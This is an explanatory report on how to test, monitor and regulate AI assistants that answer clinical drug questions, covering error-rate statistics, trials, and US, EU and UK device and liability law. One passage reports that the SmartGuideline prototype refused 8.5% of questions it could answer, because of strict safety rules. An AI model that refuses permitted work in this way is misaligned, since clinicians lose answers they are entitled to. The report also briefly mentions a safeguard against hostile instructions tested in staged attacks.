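Suppose pharmacists test the assistant on 300 questions and find no severe errors. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of severe errors is 3/300, or 1%. If the assistant answers 10,000 questions a day, the test can't rule out 100 severe errors a day, though the true number may be far lower or even zero.

This scale is realistic for a popular product. Clinicians sent OpenEvidence 271 million questions over two and a half years, an average of about 300,000 a day. The same bound allows one severe error every five days in a hospital service that handles 20 questions a day. A test that is large enough for one hospital may therefore be much too small for a company that serves a whole country.

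The next table shows roughly how many questions a test needs to reach a given upper bound. The number grows if the testers find an error or two.

| Severe errors found | Bound of 1% (100 a day in 10,000) | Bound of 0.1% (10 a day) | Bound of 0.01% (1 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

The table assumes that graders notice every severe error. If they notice only 80%, finding no severe errors in 300 answers gives an upper bound of 3/(300 × 0.8), or 1.25%. A low overall error rate can also hide a higher rate in one group of patients. If 30 of the 300 questions concern people with kidney disease, finding no severe errors in those 30 answers gives an upper bound of about 10% for that group.

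None of SmartGuideline's 436 answers contained an invented statement, which gives an upper bound of about 0.7% on the rate of such answers. At 10,000 answers a day, that would still allow nearly 70 with invented statements. The developers chose the size of the study to show that their tool invented less than ChatGPT-4o, for which they expected a rate of about 5%. They succeeded, but showing that severe errors are rare takes far more questions than showing that one tool invents less than another.

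Nobody is likely to grade 30,000 answers by hand, given that Kim and colleagues needed 18 experts for 200 questions. An AI judge could screen the answers first, but the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) found that AI judges are not enough as the only check. A developer can reasonably begin with a narrow claim and few users, then broaden the claim and add users as graded answers accumulate.

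### Why the questions must resemble real ones

The bound applies only to questions like those in the test. Suppose an assistant makes a severe error on 0.1% of easy questions and 5% of hard ones. If 10% of the test questions are hard, the overall rate is:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

If 40% of the questions pharmacists ask are hard, the rate in use is:

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.06%

Based on the test, the hospital would expect 59 severe errors in 10,000 questions, but it would get 206, even though the assistant had not changed.

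Developers can make a test too easy without meaning to. The questions in the SmartGuideline study came from the national guidelines and drug information that the assistant searches, so those sources usually contained the answers. A real enquiry may concern a drug that those sources barely cover, or a patient with several diseases.

A test can also be hard in ways that don't match how people use the product. The MHRA's phase 2 report describes TORTUS, a product that drafts notes of medical consultations. A safeguard meant to stop people from manipulating the software with hostile instructions worked well in staged attacks but had no significant effect in real use, because doctors weren't attacking the software.

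The best source of test questions for the pharmacist's assistant is the hospital's own file of past enquiries. Testers should draw from it at random and keep the questions that took a pharmacist all afternoon or never got a clear answer. They can add questions about dangerous drugs, provided they report those results separately or weight them to match the share of such questions in real enquiries. Some questions should stay hidden from the developers, who might otherwise tune the system to the test.

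### From a silent trial to daily use

In a silent trial, the assistant answers real questions as they arrive, but the pharmacists handling them never see its answers. Reviewers later compare its answers with the pharmacists' own. The hospital gets a realistic sample without exposing patients to the assistant's advice. The TORTUS team used this kind of set-up, which the MHRA calls a shadow run, to find out how well its safeguards worked outside the laboratory.

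A silent trial can't show what pharmacists do with the answers, so some pharmacists have to use the assistant in a live trial, perhaps with a second pharmacist checking every reply at first. The hospital should decide in advance what would stop the live trial, such as a single reply that omits a life-threatening harm.

Monitoring after release can't rely on complaints, because users seldom report a warning they never knew was missing. It can't rely on injuries either, since lung damage from a drug may appear years after the answer. Reviewers have to keep grading a random sample of answers against lists of necessary facts. If a new fault affects 2% of answers and they grade 50 a week, the chance that the sample contains at least one faulty answer is:

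1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64

After four weeks and 200 answers, the chance that the fault has shown up at least once is 98%. A rarer fault takes longer to show up, so reviewers should check more of the answers about high-risk drugs.

Monitoring should also cover how carefully pharmacists check the assistant's drafts. Participants in the MHRA's workshops expected users to check less carefully as a product proved reliable, and suggested tracking how long users spend on a draft and how much they change. These measures are rough, because a good draft also needs little editing. Planting omissions in practice enquiries would measure attention more directly.

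Results can change even when the software hasn't got worse. Octopath, a cancer-detection tool in the same programme, found about 91% of cases overall, but the figure varied noticeably from week to week as the patients changed. With thousands of answers a day, a hospital will also detect differences too small to matter. The MHRA advises setting thresholds by clinical importance as well as statistics.

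Any change to the model, prompt, library or search settings calls for a retest. The MHRA describes a plan for managing such changes to Safe Summarisation, an NHS tool that summarises hospital stays at discharge. The plan covers changes to the prompt, the reference data and the underlying model, and states what evidence each change needs and who must approve it. The team continuously monitors invented content and completeness, and a change can't go ahead until it meets set limits on both.

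For the pharmacist's assistant, a retest could run the old and new versions on the same questions, so reviewers need to read only the answers that differ in substance. The retest should also include some new questions, because a new version can do better on familiar questions and worse on others. The hospital also has to be able to restore the old version quickly.

The library needs its own tests because it changes far more often than the model. Somebody should ask the assistant about a new late harm the day after a regulator announces it, and ask again after someone removes or replaces an old guideline in the library. Ahmed and colleagues found that one outdated document can make the model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have got right.

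### Whether the assistant has to beat a pharmacist

Clinicians also leave things out, so it would be wrong to reject an assistant just because it makes some errors. If pharmacists miss a late harm in 4% of replies and the assistant would cut that to 2%, rejecting it would hurt patients. Doctors at the MHRA's workshops acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee better than 99% accuracy in their own notes, although some of the experts advising the programme wanted AI transcription to do better than 99%.

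Counting human errors fairly is difficult, however. In 53.7% of cases where patients in the AI Clinician study had low blood pressure by the researchers' definition, doctors gave little or no fluid and no drug to raise it. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The doctors could see things that the records left out. Also, nobody carried out the system's choices, so their consequences were never observed.

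"Unaided clinicians" are the wrong comparison because a drug-information pharmacist normally works with a label, a drug database and PubMed. In the test by Ipema and colleagues, such pharmacists scored higher than every chatbot. A fair trial would randomly assign real enquiries to pharmacists with their usual sources or to pharmacists with the same sources and the assistant, and would give both groups the same time. Graders who didn't know which group had written a reply would mark it against a list of necessary facts, giving more weight to dangerous omissions. The researchers would need about 1,100 replies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2%.

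An assistant that clearly outperforms pharmacists on average could still spread its errors more widely. A pharmacist who forgets that amiodarone can damage the lungs puts their own enquirers at risk, and a colleague may well remember. If an assistant's search misses the same fact, every hospital that uses it may get the same incomplete answer on the same day. Graders should therefore also record which errors the assistant introduced and how many replies repeated each one.

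## What regulators require before clinical use

A hospital can ask a company for all of this evidence, but the law may not require the company to produce any of it. That depends largely on whether the law classes the assistant as a medical device, a category that covers software as well as scanners and pacemakers. Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom each defined the category before such assistants existed, and their definitions differ.

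### The four American conditions

In 2016 Congress excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device, under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exemption. The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January without first asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The agency issued a corrected version on 29 January.

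A doctor might tell an assistant that a 72-year-old patient has reflux and takes clopidogrel, and ask whether the patient should stay on omeprazole. The assistant is exempt only if it meets all four conditions.

1. No scans or signals: the software must not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or continuous readings from sensors. An assistant that reads typed questions and published papers passes. It would fail if it interpreted the patient's heart trace.

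2. Medical information: the software has to work from information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines, peer-reviewed studies and drug labels. The FDA accepts similar material if someone has independently verified it as accurate, reliable and "not omitting material information". An assistant that searches magazine columns or the open web would have trouble here.

3. Support for a professional: the software has to inform the judgement of a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or other licensed professional without replacing it. A ranked list of options passes, but "stop omeprazole today" is a specific directive and fails.

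4. Independent review: the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA excludes urgent decisions because the user is unlikely to have time to check.

The main change in January concerned the third condition. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules for software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could decide to enforce the rules without a new law.

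A company whose assistant meets all four conditions doesn't have to show the FDA any test results before doctors use it. The government can still end the exemption for a particular function by formal order if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health.

### Whether a list of citations is enough

An assistant can leave out relevant evidence even when it cites its sources and so seems to meet the fourth condition easily. The answer about PPIs and dementia cited two sound papers but omitted a third, which linked long use to a higher risk. The search may never have retrieved that third paper.

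The company's best argument relies on the wording of the statute. Congress required that a professional be able to review "the basis for such recommendations", and a paper the software never retrieved was not part of the basis. Textbooks and human searches miss papers too, and if one missed study turned a search tool into a device, hardly any search tool would be exempt. The exemption also depends on what the software is intended to do, and a company can intend its users to check the sources even though it can't promise a complete search. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, said the agency had added conditions that arguably had no basis in the statute.

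The best argument against the company is that the condition exists to let doctors use their own judgement, and a doctor can't weigh a study without knowing about it. Reading the two cited papers would only make the doctor more confident in an incomplete answer. The FDA warns that people who rely too much on software may fail to act because nothing prompted them to. It recommends that the software show users what is unknown as well as what is known, and that it base recommendations on inputs that "do not omit material information".

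Two of the FDA's examples, which nearly settle the matter, describe software that ranks drugs for a patient by analysing a database of clinical studies. The software for cancer drugs passes because it explains how the studies were selected, identifies the full reports, summarises the strength of each study and points out the studies that best match the patient. It also gives the warnings and contraindications from the current label. The software for depression drugs fails because it doesn't provide the full reports, identify the best-matching studies or show considerations such as the label's warnings.

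By that standard, a bare list of links is probably not enough. A link to a paywalled paper is doubtful too, since the doctor may be unable to open the full report. But the FDA doesn't say that a single missed study disqualifies a product, and by "inputs" it may mean mainly the data the software takes from the patient's record. The guidance also isn't binding, and companies may meet the condition in other ways.

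There would be a good case for an assistant that states which sources it searched, when, and how it chose among the results, even if it missed a paper, because the doctor could see what the search covered. But doctors might not use that information, since they seem to open the sources so rarely. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

### American rules for patients' software

Congress limited the device exemption for decision-support software to software for health professionals, so a company can't use it for an assistant that advises patients. The FDA considers software a device if it supports or provides recommendations to patients or their caregivers. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted that the 2022 guidance dropped a policy of leniency towards decision support for patients.

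Many patient apps never go through an FDA review. The agency chooses not to enforce its medical device rules for many low-risk functions, and it doesn't treat general patient education as a device. But a chatbot can tell a patient that "PPIs can raise the risk of gut infections," which is education, and later in the same conversation say "you can safely stay on omeprazole," which looks like a recommendation.

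General chatbots are harder to classify. Whether a product is a medical device depends on the use its maker intends. Makers of these chatbots commonly say they don't intend them for diagnosis or treatment, though millions of people ask them about their health.

The FDA is considering new rules, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency would judge risk by how strongly the software directs the user, or acts on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. An assistant that searches the literature would probably rate low for direction and autonomy, but it could rate high for consequences if, for example, its answer led a patient with a history of bleeding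 ulcers to stop a PPI.

Under the FDA's suggested approach, companies would test the finished product and not just the language model inside it, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. That is the right thing to test, because a poor library or retriever can leave out a warning whichever model writes the answer. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients needs stricter controls, because people without medical knowledge may not recognise an error, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

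Another question in the paper is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. For advice about long-term harms, this would be reasonable only if the company had to keep checking samples of answers for missing facts.

None of this is policy yet, and the paper doesn't settle which functions are devices. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the agency not to count tools outside the statutory definition as devices. Reuter reported in November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026), that the FDA still planned to develop a policy. Covington thinks a formal policy could take months or years, because the agency published its first discussion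 paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance followed years later.

### The European Union

In the European Union, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The Medical Devices Regulation doesn't exempt software just because a professional can check its sources. Official guidance excludes software that only stores data, transmits it or performs a simple search, and software that isn't meant to benefit individual patients. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a prescribing program was a device because it used a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses.

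An assistant that only lists papers about long-term omeprazole is therefore probably not a medical device. One that uses the patient's age and other medicines to advise whether to continue the drug probably is. A written summary of the literature is harder to classify when the question mentions no patient, because it does more than a simple search but doesn't address a particular person's care.

The EU classifies medical devices by risk. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Since a patient could bleed to death after wrongly stopping a PPI, a company might find class IIa hard to defend. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body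 must assess the product before it goes on sale.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs that assessment, and this places further duties on the maker. The maker must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and design the product so that people can oversee it and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but it sets no standard for completeness.

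These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. By June 2026, negotiators had provisionally agreed to defer key obligations, so 2028 looks more likely (Arnold & Porter, *Virtual & Digital Health Digest*, 2026). A simpler duty, to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, has applied since August 2026. The Medical Devices Regulation may also change, as in January the Commission asked for evidence on proposed amendments (Arnold & Porter, *Virtual and Digital Health Digest*, 2026).

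Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* reports that OpenEvidence withdrew its app from both markets for now in late April 2026, citing regulatory uncertainty about AI systems. The company's notice, which the Spanish-language article *OpenEvidence* reproduces, names the AI Act as one source of that uncertainty. But the Act doesn't apply in the UK, and its duties for high-risk medical devices had not started in the EU, so the existing device rules were probably part of the company's concern too.

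### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules. The MHRA's guidance on software resembles the American condition about independent review. Software that gives professionals information for a decision may not count as a medical device, because the professionals ultimately rely on their own knowledge. It may count as one if it interprets data that the professionals don't review.

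Under the 2002 rules, a text-based assistant that counted as a medical device would probably be in class I, the lowest-risk class. The company could then declare for itself that the product complies and register it with the MHRA. The agency has said it intends to move more software into higher classes.

Companies that applied for the first round of the AI Airlock, the MHRA's testing programme, most often mentioned difficulty working out whether their product was a medical device, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*.

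The NHS in England has two safety standards for health software, which apply whether or not the product is a medical device. DCB0129 is for the manufacturer, and DCB0160 is for the organisation that puts the product into use. Each party has to keep its own hazard log and write its own safety case report.

Splitting the work this way suits a literature assistant. The manufacturer can test whether its search finds papers on the lung damage that amiodarone causes, but only the hospital knows whether its pharmacists have time to open them. Neither standard sets a maximum error rate or requires a test for missing facts, so the manufacturer or the hospital has to identify incomplete answers as a hazard.

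### What the AI Airlock found

The AI Airlock tested SmartGuideline, a retrieval-based guideline assistant made by AutoMedica. SmartGuideline searches material from NICE, which writes national guidelines for the NHS, and part of the British National Formulary (BNF), the standard British drug reference. Doctors put questions to either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o without knowing which they were using.

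The SmartGuideline prototype shows that preventing invented facts can leave some questions unanswered. It invented nothing in 413 tests, while ChatGPT-4o made a major invention in 6 of 80. But SmartGuideline gave no answer in 35 tests (8.5%) even though it had the information, while ChatGPT-4o always answered. The report attributes this to strict safety rules, which made the prototype less able to handle small changes in wording.

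The prototype's library was also too narrow, since it contained only NICE guidelines and many questions were about prescribing or side effects. Performance improved significantly after AutoMedica added some of the BNF's drug data. In the later version, the share of questions left unanswered fell to 1.1%.

Nineteen trainee GPs also tried SmartGuideline. All thought its answers had moderate or strong support from the scientific and clinical consensus, and 83% found the answers at least moderately well explained. However, 28% saw a potential for bias, mostly because they felt the national guidelines didn't always represent diverse populations. These ratings are encouraging about what the answers contained, but they are weak evidence that nothing was missing, because to notice an omission the trainees would have needed to know what each answer should have included.

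Another product in the programme, OncoFlow, matches breast cancer patients to treatment guidelines. Its best version retrieved the relevant European and NICE guidelines with 92% accuracy, but it tended to overgeneralise where the guidelines had gaps. In the project's survey of 16 clinicians, 56% wanted a detailed explanation of any uncertainty, 44% wanted uncertain outputs flagged, and none wanted the uncertainty left out. The MHRA doesn't treat the programme's report as formal guidance, so these results don't set a standard that other assistants must meet.

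### Staged permission in Utah

Utah is testing a different approach, in which physicians review an AI's prescriptions closely at first, then less closely in stages. The AI prescribes acne treatments in the pilot, which Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026.

The pilot concerns prescribing, not searching the literature, but a hospital could supervise an assistant in similar stages. A pharmacist could approve each of the first 100 answers before anyone used it, then check the next 400 afterwards. By the rule of three, finding no serious errors in the first 100 answers would put an upper bound of 3% on the serious error rate, and finding none in all 500 would lower it to 0.6%. Such a rate may be tolerable for acne creams but is harder to accept for advice about taking amiodarone for ten years, so riskier drugs would need longer stages.

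Review is also easier in Utah, where a physician can compare an acne prescription with the patient's details. A reviewer checking an answer about a medicine's long-term effects may have to repeat the search to find a missing warning. Utah can relax its own rules on who may prescribe, but it can't waive federal device law.

### One assistant under three sets of rules

Suppose a company sells an assistant that searches guidelines, abstracts and labels, with one version for doctors and another for patients. A user enters the details of the 72-year-old woman on omeprazole.

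| Where | Version for doctors | Version for patients |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Exempt if it meets all four conditions. Independent review is the doubtful one. | A device if it makes recommendations, though the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules. |
| European Union | Probably a device, in class IIa or higher, because it uses the patient's details. A notified body assesses it, and the AI Act's high-risk duties follow later. | Probably a device for the same reason. The company also has to allow for users without medical training. |
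| Great Britain | May be a device, probably in class I. The two NHS standards apply if an English NHS hospital uses it. | More likely to be a device, because no professional reviews the data. The NHS standards apply only if the NHS provides it. |

The same gap in the evidence can therefore have very different legal consequences. If the doctor leaves out the patient's details and asks only what the literature says about long-term omeprazole, the assistant may no longer be a device in the EU, though its answer could still omit the same warning. The EU has the strongest outside check once a product counts as a device, but even a notified body could miss the omission if the company's tests measured only accuracy.

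### Who is responsible for an incomplete answer

A patient harmed because a doctor relied on an incomplete answer will usually have a claim against the doctor or the hospital if either failed to take reasonable care. Using an assistant doesn't transfer the doctor's duty of care to the company that supplies it. In Britain, since the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Montgomery*, doctors have also had to take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment.

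A doctor who missed a late harm might argue that any careful colleague would have missed it too. That argument could succeed if the only evidence was in an obscure paper, but it is much weaker if the harm was on the drug's label. The hospital may be separately at fault if it introduced the assistant without testing it or gave staff no time to check the sources.

The company's position is much less certain, because courts have been reluctant to treat information as a defective product. In 1991 an American appeals court ruled that a publisher was not liable to two readers who became critically ill after relying on its encyclopedia of mushrooms. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result for a newspaper whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes.

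An assistant's answer is information, like the text of a book, but software produces it. If the software cuts off a list of side effects after 12 entries and the patient suffers from the thirtieth, the fault looks more like a product defect than a mistake in a book. American courts have not settled how to treat such cases. FDA approval of the highest-risk devices can block some lawsuits under state law, so a company whose assistant is exempt from FDA review lacks that possible defence.

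The EU's Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. But the directive's preamble states that information is not a product, so courts will have to decide whether an answer without a warning is defective software or merely incomplete information.

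Patients may also struggle to prove what answer the assistant gave the doctor, because it can answer the same question differently the next day. A hospital can make this easier by keeping each question and answer, the software version and the retrieved passages. Those records would show whether the search missed a warning, the model left it out, or the doctor had it on the screen and didn't act on it.
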